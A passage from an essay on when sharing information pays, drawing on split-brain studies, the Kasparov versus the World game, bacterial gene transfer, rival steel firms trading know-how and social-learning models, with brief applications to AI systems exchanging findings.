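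Surgeons sometimes cut the callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. At Caltech in the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga discovered that these patients, with their eyes closed, can name a comb held in the right hand, because the left hemisphere receives touch from that hand and produces the name. They can't name a comb held in the left hand, but they can still use it to comb their hair.

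In another test, a patient sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He reports only "dog", but when he uses his left hand to draw what he saw, he draws a fire. Each half of his brain has understood its own word, but he never combines them into "hot dog". Cutting the link between the halves thus removes only the abilities that require both.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compares three patients whose callosum had been completely cut with a fourth, BT, who kept about a centimeter at the back because the surgeon stopped early when an artery was becoming congested. In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on the same hand or the other one. The table gives the number of correct answers.

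| Patient | Callosum | Same hand | Other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

BT showed no sign of disconnection in touch, vision, language or spatial tasks. The researchers had expected him to combine only visual information, because the remaining fibers mostly link visual areas. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in brain scans that activity in the two hemispheres remained coordinated in patients who kept some of these fibers. The coordination broke down only in patients who had lost all of them.

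The evidence comes from very few people and, in some tests, only a handful of trials. Results also varied among patients with a complete cut. NR arranged colored blocks into patterns equally well with both hands, possibly because he had practiced similar tasks in rehabilitation. Pinto and colleagues had earlier reported patients with a complete cut who could respond with either hand to things on either side. Bekir and colleagues suspect cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere makes a movement that the other can see or feel. If so, those patients' hemispheres were exchanging information through the outside world, as two people do.

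BT's case counts against the idea that performance rises steadily with internal bandwidth. Nobody counted the fibers in his remnant, but if it held a tenth of the original number, he lost 90% of the channel and none of the abilities tested. He may have needed time to adapt, though. Researchers tested him about six years after surgery, and some patients with similar remnants had shown partial disconnection when tested within six months. Miller's team thinks that signals from the front of BT's brain took a new route through the back.

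Compatibility probably helped too, since BT's hemispheres had spent 22 years learning to use each other's signals before the operation. A cable between two strangers' brains would have the bandwidth, but each brain would first have to learn what the other's signals meant.

### Kasparov against the world

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a single game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated this World Team, and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. He said he had never put so much effort into a game, and he later called it the greatest in the history of chess.

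*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the game to argue that brains joined by language combine poorly. The voters had about 5,000 times as many synapses (connections between neurons) as Kasparov but lost. Yudkowsky's explanation is that Kasparov's synapses could communicate at high bandwidth, while his opponents had to put their ideas into words. None of them could analyze a position and copy that state of mind into a hundred teammates, who would each explore a variation and merge the results.

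Yudkowsky himself points out two weaknesses in the example. Most of the voters were not strong enough players to contribute much, so the count of 5,000 brains is misleading. He added the more serious weakness in a footnote, after learning that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World Team's public forum. Kasparov was therefore drawing on the team's ideas as well as his own, while the team could not follow his reasoning. Yudkowsky concedes that this weakens the evidence substantially.

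Voting is another confound. A chess position typically allows 30 to 40 legal moves, so a vote conveys about five bits. Someone who had studied a line for hours could convey no more with a vote than someone who had guessed, although they could also try to persuade others on the forum. A team that let its best analyst decide might have done better over the same channel. Speed of communication was hardly the problem, since each pair of moves took about two days.

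By Yudkowsky's own account, the World Team also played far better than its strongest members could have alone. Text and voting were enough to make weaker players a serious opponent for the world champion. The game therefore illustrates the benefits of sharing at least as well as its failures, and a single game is not enough evidence to separate the effect of bandwidth from those of skill, voting and spying.

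Yudkowsky thinks that an extra decade produces much more scientific progress than extra scientists do, and that the huge growth in the number of scientists since 1970 has brought surprisingly little. He offers this as an impression and says that the sociology of science isn't his field. The implications for AI depend on the cause of this pattern, if it is real. If each discovery has to wait for the one before it, thousands of AI copies would hit the same limit. If the cause is slow communication, years of schooling or bad institutions, which he thinks is more likely, a single AI spread over more hardware could avoid much of the problem.

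### What a few bits can carry

The case for sharing doesn't require speech to be fast. A message only has to pick out one of the possibilities the listener can already imagine, and 20 bits can identify one in a million. Zheng and Meister give the example of a paralyzed person telling a robotic exoskeleton "Siri: sip beer". Those three words are enough because the machine already has everything else it needs to carry out the movement.

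Human listeners also supply most of what they understand. *Characterizing the Typical Information Curves of Diverse Languages* describes how people predict upcoming words and build up meaning while the speaker is still talking. Language seems to suit minds that take in one thing at a time. In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, Futrell and Hahn (2025) used simulations to search for codes that minimize how much of a message a receiver must remember to predict what comes next. These codes broke messages into separate parts resembling words and phrases. In terms of the import test, language is a shared format that people inherit and spend their childhood learning, after which each new message takes little effort to translate.

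A message can also be far more valuable than its length suggests. "Boil the water before you drink it" has 34 characters, carries about 34 bits of information, and takes under three seconds to say. Anyone who knows the words and has a fire and a pot can act on it at once. Nearly everyone would need far longer than a lifetime to work out alone that invisible organisms in water cause disease and that heat kills them. Because rediscovery would take so long, a channel a thousand times slower than speech would still be worth using.

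Such messages add up through what anthropologists call cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones worked out, improves some of it and passes on the result. When a brain dies, whatever it has not communicated is lost, however wide its internal channels were. Speech and writing let a discovery outlive its discoverer and reach any number of people. They also let people specialize, so that a surgeon can rely on anesthetics, steel and statistics without being able to produce any of them. No single brain has ever built up a body of knowledge like this from nothing, and one with ten times the internal bandwidth would probably still not live long enough to get far.

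The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills show how little a capable brain can do without knowledge passed down from others. In 1861 they were stranded at Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers copied the Yandruwandha in making food from a local fern called nardoo, but they probably left out steps that make it safe to live on, and both died while eating large amounts of it. They had brains as good as their neighbors' and had seen the food, but they lacked a few sentences of instruction on how to prepare it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him.

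Cumulative culture is strong evidence that a mind that starts with nothing needs others. It is weaker evidence that an AI would keep needing them, because a model trained on human writing starts with much of the knowledge people have accumulated. Whether it should keep trading with others depends on how much useful work they will do from then on, compared with what it can do itself. Internal ability also mattered in human history, as the 2008 chimpanzee example shows.

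### Copying a skill

Human beings are a poor model for AI in one important respect, because they can't copy a skill from one brain to another. A grandmaster can explain her reasons for a move, but her pupil still needs years of practice to see the board as she does. Yudkowsky calls this one of the great inefficiencies of human science, since every new researcher spends years learning what others already know. Some of the most remarkable people leave no successor because nobody knows how to train one.

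Zheng and Meister calculate that recording the strength of every synapse in a brain would take at most about 50 terabytes. A person dictating that much at 39 bits per second would need about 400,000 years, while software could send it over a link of 10 gigabits per second in about 14 hours. A person who took in 10 bits per second, day and night for a century, would receive less than 4 gigabytes in total, which the same link could carry in about three seconds.

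No one can read out a living brain in this way, and a brain with different wiring could not use the numbers. But an exact copy of a program has all the original's skills from the start. If the World Team had consisted of programs, it could have replaced its 5,000 voters with 5,000 copies of its best player. The copies would all have had that player's blind spots, however, whereas the human team could draw on people who noticed different things.

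Copying would also cover only part of the procedure Yudkowsky had in mind. A program could copy its analysis of a position to a hundred others in seconds, and each could explore a different variation. Each would then have learned something the others had not, and they would still need a way to combine what they had learned. Combining findings kept as text or as a list of moves would be easy, but if the learning had changed the programs' internal networks, they would face the same problem as the two identical AIs in the apple example.

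## Bacteria that take up each other's genes

Bacteria can copy genes from one cell to another, which people can't do with skills in their brains. A gene that evolved in one cell, such as one for an enzyme that digests a sugar or destroys a poison, often works just as well in another. Because bacteria don't plan or bargain, they also show how much exchange can happen without anyone choosing it.

A line of bacteria can gain a useful gene by mutation or by transfer. A mutation is a random change in a cell's DNA, usually a copying error, which its descendants inherit. Improvement by mutation is internal and very slow. In one laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, any given base (a letter of the DNA) changes about once in seven billion cell divisions, based on the mutation rate given in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*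 (Cooper, 2007). Bacterial populations are huge, so helpful single changes do occur, but a whole new enzyme would need a great many of them.

In horizontal gene transfer, a cell receives DNA from a cell that isn't its parent. This can happen through conjugation, in which two cells touch and one passes a strand of DNA to the other. The strand is usually a copy of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. In transformation, a cell takes up loose DNA from its surroundings. Viruses that infect bacteria also sometimes pack up DNA from one cell and inject it into the next.

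Most bacteria acquired 10 to 20% of their protein-coding genes by horizontal transfer, according to *Empirical Evidence That Complexity Limits Horizontal Gene Transfer* (Burch, Romanchuk and colleagues, 2023). Many of the genes that help bacteria survive emergencies are acquired this way. Conjugation alone accounts for 80% of the antibiotic resistance that bacteria acquire, according to an estimate cited in *Real-time visualisation of the intracellular dynamics of conjugative plasmid transfer* (Couturier, Virolle and colleagues, 2023).

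### Bandwidth within a line and between lines

DNA has four letters, so each base carries at most two bits. The *E. coli* chromosome has about 4.6 million bases, so it holds at most about 9.2 million bits, a little over a megabyte. Conjugation normally moves only a plasmid, but the F plasmid sometimes inserts itself into the chromosome and then pulls the chromosome with it into the other cell. *Novel recA-Independent Horizontal Gene Transfer in Escherichia coli K-12* gives 100 minutes as the time needed to transfer the whole chromosome.

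Couturier and colleagues watched the F plasmid move between cells on its own. The incoming strand, 108,000 bases long, stayed visible in the receiving cell for 2.9 minutes on average. If the transfer took about that long, the plasmid moved at close to the same rate as the chromosome.

The natural comparison is how long a cell takes to copy its own chromosome to pass on to its descendants. *Cell Size and the Initiation of DNA Replication in Bacteria* reports about 40 minutes, and *A Reduction in Ribonucleotide Reductase Activity Slows Down the Chromosome Replication Fork* reports 49 minutes in another strain.

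| Process | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the chromosome to another cell | 100 minutes | 1,500 |
| Passing the F plasmid to another cell | 2.9 minutes | 1,200 |
| Copying the cell's own chromosome | 40 minutes | 3,800 |
| The same, in another strain | 49 minutes | 3,100 |

A cell copies its own chromosome only two to two and a half times as fast as it can pass the chromosome to a neighbor. The gap is wider in fast-growing cells, which start new rounds of copying before the last one has finished. With about ten copying sites instead of two, such a cell copies some 16,000 bits per second, ten times the rate of transfer. That gap is still much smaller than the one between the brain's internal data rate and that of speech. The comparison is limited because the copying rate measures how fast a cell passes information to its descendants, not how fast the parts of one cell signal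 to each other.

Latency is also low, at least in the laboratory, where most receiving cells meet a donor within minutes and transfer begins almost immediately. A gene of 1,000 bases then crosses in less than two seconds. This is far faster than building the same gene through mutation, so something other than bandwidth must keep bacteria from sharing far more genes.

### Defenses against foreign DNA

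Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, the rules for turning DNA into proteins. This lets a bacterium read a gene from a distant species and make the right protein. Bacteria have always had the kind of common standard that Hanson expected AI developers to settle on, so they don't face the problem Yudkowsky described, in which two AIs each have a private concept of an apple.

Many bacteria, though, carry restriction-modification systems, which destroy much foreign DNA before the cell can read it. One enzyme cuts DNA at a certain short sequence, and another protects the cell's own copies of that sequence by marking them chemically. DNA from a cell that uses the same marks also escapes cutting. Haudiquet, Moura de Sousa and colleagues (2022) explain in *Selfish, promiscuous and sometimes useful* that strains with compatible systems exchange more DNA than other strains do.

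Dimitriu, Marchant and colleagues (2019), in *Bacteria from natural populations transfer plasmids mostly towards their kin*, measured how well 14 strains from grazing cattle passed on two plasmids. On average, a strain passed one plasmid to its own clones 29 times as efficiently as to an unrelated strain, and the other plasmid 40 times as efficiently. Transfer to close relatives that weren't clones was no more efficient than transfer to unrelated strains. This sharp drop suggests that one or a few genes block the plasmids, because transfer should have declined gradually with genetic distance if the plasmids had just worked less well in less similar cells. The researchers also confirmed that a working restriction system in the receiving cell reduces transfer.

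These defenses are a crude way of checking incoming DNA. Viruses and plasmids that burden the cell arrive by the same routes as useful genes, and a cell that lets everything in may die. But a strict defense can also keep out genes the cell needs. *Indirect Fitness Benefits Enable the Spread of Host Genes Promoting Costly Transfer* (Dimitriu, Misevic and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment on bacteria whose CRISPR, an immune system that recognizes particular foreign sequences, blocked plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance. When antibiotics made those plasmids valuable, the population quickly lost its immunity to them, because the cells that could still receive the plasmids survived.

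### Genes that depend on other genes

A gene that gets past the defenses still has to work in its new cell. Genes for copying DNA and building proteins move between species less often than genes for enzymes that process food or break down poisons. In 1999, Jain, Rivera and Lake proposed the complexity hypothesis, which explains this by suggesting that a protein that has to fit together with many others will probably fail in a cell where those others have evolved differently. The ribosome, which builds proteins, has dozens of parts that must match, whereas an enzyme that destroys an antibiotic can often work alone.

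Comparisons of genomes mostly fit this idea. *Complexity, connectivity, and duplicability as barriers to lateral gene transfer* (Wellner, Lurie and Gophna, 2007) found that the proteins made by transferred genes interact with fewer other proteins. But such comparisons can only find transfers that lasted, and they can't easily separate the effect of a gene's connections from the effect of its function.

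Burch and colleagues used old genome sequencing records for a more direct test. Laboratories used to cut a species' DNA into random fragments, put the fragments into *E. coli* on plasmids, and sequence the fragments they recovered from the cells that grew, so a gene that harmed *E. coli* would turn up less often than expected. The researchers counted how often each gene appeared in the records for 74 species, corrected for its length and position, and compared 1,295 genes that had counterparts in *E. coli*.

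Genes with more connections transferred less well. Burch and colleagues found that the number of connections mattered more when the foreign and native versions of a gene were less alike, as it should if the trouble is poor fit. The first result alone doesn't prove the hypothesis, because an extra copy of a gene might also do harm by making too much of a protein. But that harm should occur even when the two versions are identical.

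The effect is small, however. The number of connections explained 16% of the variation in how well genes transferred, and only 2% after the researchers controlled for each gene's function and normal activity. They think the second figure is too low, because well-connected genes also tend to be active and to have certain functions, so the correction removes some of the real effect. Even so, among the most connected genes, those that transferred best and those that transferred worst mostly coded for parts of the ribosome, and the researchers could see no difference between the two groups.

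An earlier experiment with 44 genes from a single donor species detected no effect of the number of connections a gene has, which Burch and colleagues attribute to the small sample. *Gene transferability and sociality do not correlate with gene connectivity*, a 2022 comparison of bacterial genomes, also found no relationship. The complexity hypothesis probably describes a real tendency, but that number is a poor guide to whether any particular gene will transfer.

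The sequencing test also covered only genes that *E. coli* already had in some form. Replacing an existing gene is a different task from adding one with a new function, and many of the most valuable imported genes, including most resistance genes, add new functions. Yudkowsky's worry that an improvement to one program would be hard to fit into another applies best to replacements.

### When good mutations compete

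Suppose one cell in a population acquires a mutation that makes it grow 5% faster, and another acquires a different mutation that makes it grow 4% faster (both figures are invented). If the cells can't exchange genes, the faster cell's descendants replace the other's, and the second mutation is lost until it arises again in the faster line. Biologists call this clonal interference. If the cells can exchange genes, a descendant may get both mutations and grow about 9% faster.

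Cooper tested how much this matters by growing 32 populations of *E. coli* for 1,000 generations. All carried the F plasmid, but in half he had deleted a gene that the plasmid needs for transfer. Half of each group also lacked a DNA repair gene, which made mutations about 30 times as frequent. The table gives the average gain in fitness, which measures how well the evolved bacteria grow in competition with their ancestor.

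| | With exchange | Without exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent mutations | 43% | 32% |
| Rare mutations | 32% | 29% |

A thirtyfold increase in mutations raised the gain by three percentage points without gene exchange and by 11 with it. The increase produced more good mutations in both cases, but populations that couldn't combine them lost most of the extra ones. Software agents that work on separate branches of a program can lose good changes in a similar way.

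Cooper also followed mutations in one gene, *spoT*, that had helped bacteria in a nearly identical environment. These mutations took an average of 300 generations to spread through the whole population in four lines with exchange, and 900 in two lines without it. In one of the lines without exchange, bacteria with the mutation began 3.4% fitter than their rivals and later fell 2.6% behind. Their fitness relative to the ancestor had not fallen, so the rivals must have gained beneficial mutations.

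Exchange might also help by separating a good mutation from harmful ones in the same cell. Cooper checked three lines with exchange and estimated that harmful mutations could have appreciably slowed the spread of the *spoT* mutation in only one of them, so the main benefit was probably combining good mutations.

The experiment leaves out much of the burden of exchange, though, because the lines without exchange also carried the plasmid, which lowers a cell's fitness by about 7%. With frequent mutations, the lines with exchange ended up about 8% fitter than those without, barely enough to offset that loss. With rare mutations, the advantage was about 2%, which doesn't offset it. The comparison is rough, and over a longer period the benefit could keep growing while the loss stayed the same or shrank. But it suggests that a population gains from maintaining a means of exchange only when its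 members are finding enough different things to share.

A later experiment, reported in *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli* (Peabody, Li and Kao, 2017), used a strain in which any cell could both give and receive genes. Populations with both frequent mutations and gene exchange did best, and the researchers identified a mating that had combined two beneficial mutations in one fitter descendant. Chance played a large part in which mutations came together.

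### Why a donor gives

A bacterium that donates genes usually gets nothing back. Conjugation slows its growth, and a virus that carries its genes to another cell generally has to burst the donor to get out. A cell that receives a useful gene may also compete with the donor for food. The test for giving knowledge out therefore implies that a bacterium should not share its genes.

The main explanation is that the donor often doesn't control the transfer. Plasmids and viruses are mobile genetic elements, stretches of DNA with genes for their own spread. An element that is copied into more cells becomes more common, even if it slows the growth of every cell that carries it. Useful genes travel with it when they happen to be on the same piece of DNA. Haudiquet and colleagues cite a rough calculation that the viruses from a single burst culture of *Staphylococcus aureus* could contain enough bacterial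 DNA for up to 20,000 whole chromosomes.

Many mobile elements transfer more when their host cell is under stress. For example, DNA damage triggers an emergency response that also activates viruses dormant in the cell's chromosome. An element that leaves a dying cell survives, so evolution favors elements that respond this way. Their departure may kill the donor, even though it can look like the cell is being generous in a crisis. Many of the defenses described above are also carried on mobile elements, where they keep out competing elements and protect the cell as a side effect.

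Transformation needs no willing donor either, because the DNA is already loose. The receiving cell's own genes usually control when it takes DNA up.

A cell's own genes can still favor giving if the receivers tend to carry the same genes. Biologists express the condition as Hamilton's rule,

relatedness × benefit to the receiver > cost to the donor,

where relatedness measures how much likelier than average a receiver is to share the donor's gene for giving. If giving costs 2% of the donor's growth and brings the receiver 10% (again invented figures), relatedness has to exceed 0.2. At zero, when donors give to anyone, the gene for giving dies out however useful the gift.

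The burden can be much higher than 2%. In the 2016 study, Dimitriu and colleagues used a plasmid that transfers unusually often, and it cut the growth rate of one *E. coli* strain by 54%. The same plasmid cut growth by only 6.4% in a mutant of that strain that was a poor donor, so most of the slowdown came from giving. The original strain passed the plasmid to its own kind five times as readily as to a competing strain. The researchers showed that genes that promote giving can spread when donors favor their own kind in this way, or simply when they live among close relatives.

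Jamieson-Lane and Blasius (2021), in *Comment on "Indirect Fitness Benefits Enable the Spread of Host Genes"*, corrected the algebra in the study's mathematical model and got very different results. They still accepted the study's experiments and simulations as solid evidence that selection can favor donors. The original team defended its interpretation in *Bacteria can be selected to help beneficial plasmids spread*, stressing that the plasmid must be beneficial and that its recipients must be more likely than other bacteria to carry the donor's gene.

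## Steel firms that traded know-how with rivals

Companies are a better test than bacteria of when sharing benefits the sharer, because companies can refuse to share what they know, while bacteria pass on genes without deciding to. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, the innovation researcher von Hippel (1988) found that engineers at competing American steel companies regularly helped one another with know-how that their employers could have kept secret. He also built a simple model of when such help makes sense for both sides.

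### What the steelmakers traded

The companies ran minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. About 40 producers had some 60 such plants in the United States. Von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 steel companies, mostly by telephone. He chose the four largest minimill companies, picked six others at random, and added Quanex because some interviewees told him it behaved differently.

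Managers at the other ten said that their staff traded know-how about making steel, sometimes with direct competitors. Typically, an engineer with a problem phoned someone at another company whom he had met at a conference. The person he called helped if the information wasn't vital to his own employer and the caller seemed likely to be useful later. Some companies trained a rival's workers free of charge or sent people to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Nobody kept count of favors, but people who accepted help felt obliged to return it. Managers at Bayou Steel and Chaparral said that the exchange "must be reciprocal".

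Most of the know-how the firms developed was modest, such as a flatter furnace roof that would speed up loading. Small savings still mattered because many of the products were commodities. A ton of wire rod cost $284 to make in 1981, including $60 for labor and $45 for energy.

A few findings were worth far more. For several years, one minimill earned an extra $140 a ton because only it could roll a certain shape. Then its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated its sales department. The method had stayed secret for years, which suggests that the engineers' exchanges were more than unavoidable leaks. But the disclosure also suggests that the person who decides whether to share may care less than his employer does about keeping valuable knowledge exclusive.

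Quanex didn't trade know-how and allowed no plant visits. It said it had nothing to learn from the minimills, though some of the other managers disputed this. It also considered other specialty steel makers its real competitors, and secrecy was normal among them. Early interviews in other industries showed similar variation. Trading seemed widespread among aerospace companies and makers of waferboard, a wood panel similar to plywood, but rare or absent among companies that made powdered-metal parts or the enzyme Klenow.

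The steel evidence comes from managers' accounts of their own companies, and von Hippel could not verify who had traded with whom. He offered the case as proof that such trading exists, and it supports that much because the managers independently gave detailed and very similar descriptions.

### Ironmakers who published their designs

The steel engineers helped only selected people. In 1983, the economic historian Robert Allen described more open sharing among ironmakers in England's Cleveland district between 1850 and 1875. They saved fuel by building taller furnaces and blowing hotter air into them. Some of the ironmakers who exceeded previous heights or temperatures reported the furnace's design and performance in print or to professional societies. Any competitor could use the figures, including companies that had not yet entered the industry.

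Allen called this sharing of know-how "collective invention." Bessen and Nuvolari credit him as the first to identify nineteenth-century examples of such sharing, and they argue that later evidence shows it wasn't exceptional. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) examines another case, the steam engine used for pumping in Cornwall.

Allen found the ironmakers' openness puzzling. In a competitive industry, when every firm has better furnaces, the price of iron falls, and so does the income of the company that released the design. He suggested that owners might have wanted the publicity, been unable to keep the designs secret, or profited from openness under special conditions. Von Hippel thought the ironmakers were probably trading know-how, as the steelmakers did. They could have withheld anything that was still valuable as a secret, or published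 it only later. This is hard to test because the written record seldom shows what people withheld.

### When a trade pays both sides

In von Hippel's model, two rivals each hold one finding that the other lacks. A finding is worth R to a company when its rival also has it, and an extra D when the rival doesn't. Each company either gives its finding or keeps it. The table shows one company's payoff, with invented figures of 100 for R and 40 for D.

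| | Rival gives | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Company gives | 2R = 200 | R = 100 |
| Company keeps | 2R + D = 240 | R + D = 140 |

Let R be the value of a finding and D the added value of being the only firm that has it. If two firms share their findings, each has two findings but no exclusive value, for a total of 2R. If both keep their findings secret, each has one finding and its exclusive value, for a total of R + D. Trading is therefore better for both when R > D.

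In a single exchange, however, neither company has a reason to give. A company gets 40 more by keeping its finding, whether the rival gives (240 instead of 200) or keeps (140 instead of 100). If both companies reason this way, each gets 140 instead of 200. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. The usual definition also requires that steady cooperation beat taking turns at cheating each other. Here that means 4R > 3R + D, which again simplifies to R > D.

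Repetition can solve the problem. Suppose that a company never trades again with a rival that has cheated it, and that after each exchange there is a chance q that the two will have something to trade again. Cheating gains D once and loses R − D in every later exchange. The expected number of later exchanges is q/(1 − q), so honesty pays when

D < (R − D) × q/(1 − q), which simplifies to q > D/R.

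With the figures in the table, q has to exceed 40%. Engineers who expect to spend their careers in one industry can easily meet that condition. They also find out quickly whether a colleague's advice was honest, because they try it at once. But if both sides know which exchange will be their last, neither has a reason to share know-how in that exchange, and so neither has a reason to share it in the one before.

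Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged most know-how freely. When a competition for an important government contract approached, they stopped sharing anything that could affect who won, then resumed after the award. The same know-how had more exclusive value before the deadline because a rival had no time to work it out independently. Suppose R stays at 100 while D rises from 40 to 150. Each company still gets 200 if both trade, but now gets 250 if both keep their know-how. Both do better without the trade, so there is no longer a dilemma for repeated trading to solve.

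According to *Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (von Hippel, 1986), oil geologists behaved in much the same way. They often traded data about an area until a few weeks before companies had to bid for drilling rights there. Until then, anyone who wanted the data could hire a contractor to collect it.

Von Hippel expected know-how trading to be common, mainly because he thought any competent company could reproduce most know-how with some time and money.

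His model leaves out the cost of translating and checking a rival's finding. If that cost is K, mutual trade is worth 2R − K to each company, which is better than keeping findings private only when R > D + K. The steelmakers could mostly ignore K because they ran similar equipment, and one engineer could often explain a solution to another by telephone. K could be much larger between AI systems with different designs.

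### Ideas that need a reply

Repeated trading deters cheating only if the victim notices in time to respond. A company that receives a misleading idea may discover the problem months later, after it has given away several good ideas. Economists have shown that rivals can still share honestly if each needs the other's last idea to find the next one.

In their model, two companies take turns. One has an idea that lowers production costs. If it describes the idea truthfully, the other has a chance p of finding an improvement, which it can describe in turn. Each improvement is worth b times as much as the one before, with b less than one. The companies compete for a share c of their customers, and each has its other customers to itself. A company keeps everything it saves on the customers it has to itself, but competition passes the saving on to the contested customers unless the company's costs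 are lower than its rival's.

Suppose that a company has an idea worth v per customer. By keeping quiet it earns an extra cv on the contested customers. By telling its rival, it gives that up and can expect further improvements worth pbv, then (pb)²v, and so on. These add up to v × pb/(1 − pb), which it earns on the share 1 − c that it has to itself. Telling pays when

(1 − c) × pb/(1 − pb) ≥ c, which simplifies to pb ≥ c.

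If p is 0.5 and b is 0.95, pb is 0.475, so two companies that compete for a tenth of their customers will share honestly, but two that compete for half of them won't. If they compete for every customer, c is 1 and honest sharing is never worthwhile, because pb is always less than one.

The result depends on each idea building on the last. If the rival could find its next idea anyway, a company could send it a useless idea and keep receiving good ones without being noticed until the exchange ended. When ideas build on one another, a company that misleads its rival also loses the improvements the rival would have made.

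In the same model, a company that has built up a stock of ideas with one partner must share the whole stock to start a conversation with a third company, which can at first return only one more idea. With the values above and a tenth of customers contested, a company will share its stock only if it holds six ideas or fewer. Poorly developed ideas can therefore spread widely, while the most valuable ones tend to stay with the few companies that developed them.

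### Selling a finding the buyer hasn't seen

Companies could avoid relying on a rival's goodwill by selling their findings. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why markets in information work badly. A buyer can't tell what information is worth to him until he has it, and by then he has "in effect acquired it without cost". If he has to decide before seeing it, he can go only by what similar information has usually been worth, so he will pay too much for some findings and turn down others he needs.

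Once information is sold, any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost, which destroys the seller's monopoly. Patents and other legal rights help only partly, because using information in a product tends to reveal some of it, employees take it with them when they change jobs, and it is hard to define where one piece of information ends and a similar one begins.

Informal trading avoids part of this problem. The engineers don't have to agree on a price, and the one asking for help reveals how much he knows by his questions, so the other can judge whether he is worth helping. One bad judgment does little harm when the favors are many and small. But a single mistake with very valuable know-how does too much harm, and oil and chemical experts told von Hippel that this is why their industries sometimes used formal licenses and sales instead.

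A company that learns something through informal trading can trade it again to a firm that doesn't know it, so the original holder may lose more exclusive value than it expected. Some of the steel managers tried to avoid helping direct rivals but knew that the information might reach those rivals through others.

Neither of Arrow's problems arises between copies of an AI system that serve the same owner, because neither copy is selling anything.

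### Whether copying is enough

A company that only takes know-how from others gets findings without doing research. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, examined whether this kind of copying is the best strategy, using a model of an imaginary animal, the snerdwump. Its environment is always in one of two states, and each state calls for a different behavior. The right behavior raises an animal's fitness by b and the wrong one lowers it by b. Some snerdwumps work out the right behavior themselves, and the effort lowers their fitness. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes no effort in the simplest version of the model. In each generation, something disturbs the environment with probability u, after which either state is equally likely.

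Every copied behavior goes back to an animal that once worked it out. If a share x of the population copies, that animal lived one generation ago with probability 1 − x, two generations ago with probability x(1 − x), and so on. The behavior is worth having only if nothing has disturbed the environment since. Adding up all the possibilities gives a copier's expected gain:

b(1 − x)(1 − u) / [1 − x(1 − u)].

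The gain from copying falls as copying becomes more common, because the copied information gets older. In Rogers's numerical example, b is 1, u is 0.8, and animals that learn for themselves make a net gain of 0.1. The first copier gains 0.2. Copying then spreads until copiers make up 56% of the population, at which point they also gain only 0.1, so everyone is as well off as before copying began. If the whole population copied, the gain would be zero.

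This result follows from the model's assumptions that copiers never improve anything and choose whom to copy at random. According to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, researchers at first regarded copying as a kind of parasitism, but in later models it benefits whole populations under a range of conditions. The paper also notes that people in laboratory experiments copy less than is optimal in the models.

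Copiers had better information to work with in a 2010 computer tournament. Rendell and colleagues invited people to submit programs that controlled simulated agents, and 104 entries competed. The agents could learn any of 100 behaviors. Most behaviors earned little, a few earned a lot, and the amounts changed over time. In each round an agent could try a new behavior at random, observe another agent's behavior, or use a behavior it already knew. An agent earned nothing in rounds it spent learning. Agents that earned more had more offspring running the same program. The winning entry learned almost entirely by observation.

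Copying did well because agents mostly used the best behavior they knew, so anyone who watched them saw behaviors they had already tested and selected. If payoffs follow an exponential distribution, as they did in a later version of the tournament, and average 1, the best of five random behaviors has an average payoff of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3. Copying an agent that uses the best of five behaviors it knows therefore yields, on average, more than twice the payoff of trying one behavior at random, as long as the copy succeeds. An agent that used a behavior also learned its current payoff and could switch if the payoff had dropped, so outdated information could disappear.

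That later version, in which 51 entries competed for €25,000, let agents spend a round improving a behavior they already knew. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, found that improved behaviors earned more but that making improvements generally wasn't profitable. The improver gave up a round of income, while others could copy the improved behavior. Entries that did more of their learning by copying tended to score higher. Those that spent more time on improvements tended to score slightly lower, although that statistical link was weak. Entries that made improvements only in certain conditions did best while behaviors were still getting better. Once most behaviors were highly refined, simple copiers did well.

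People also build on one another's work when they can see it. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that at least half the lines of code were new in only 3.8% of entries. Half the entries scored above 0.9 for similarity to the current leader, where 1 means identical.

In the tournaments, though, an agent that used a behavior couldn't hide it. The results therefore show how much an agent can gain by copying others who can't prevent it, but not whether agents would keep sharing if they could stop, or keep making improvements if copiers took most of the benefit.

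### What changes for a self-improving system

The condition R > D also applies to AI systems, but the values may be very different. The minimills could both profit from a shared saving, partly because they were taking business from older, larger steelworks. Two AI systems can both profit from a better research method while there is plenty of other work to do or other competitors to beat. But if they are racing each other for a single lasting lead, a finding they both have gives neither an advantage. R then falls toward zero, and D includes whatever the winner gets. This matches the case in the turn-taking model where the rivals compete for every customer.

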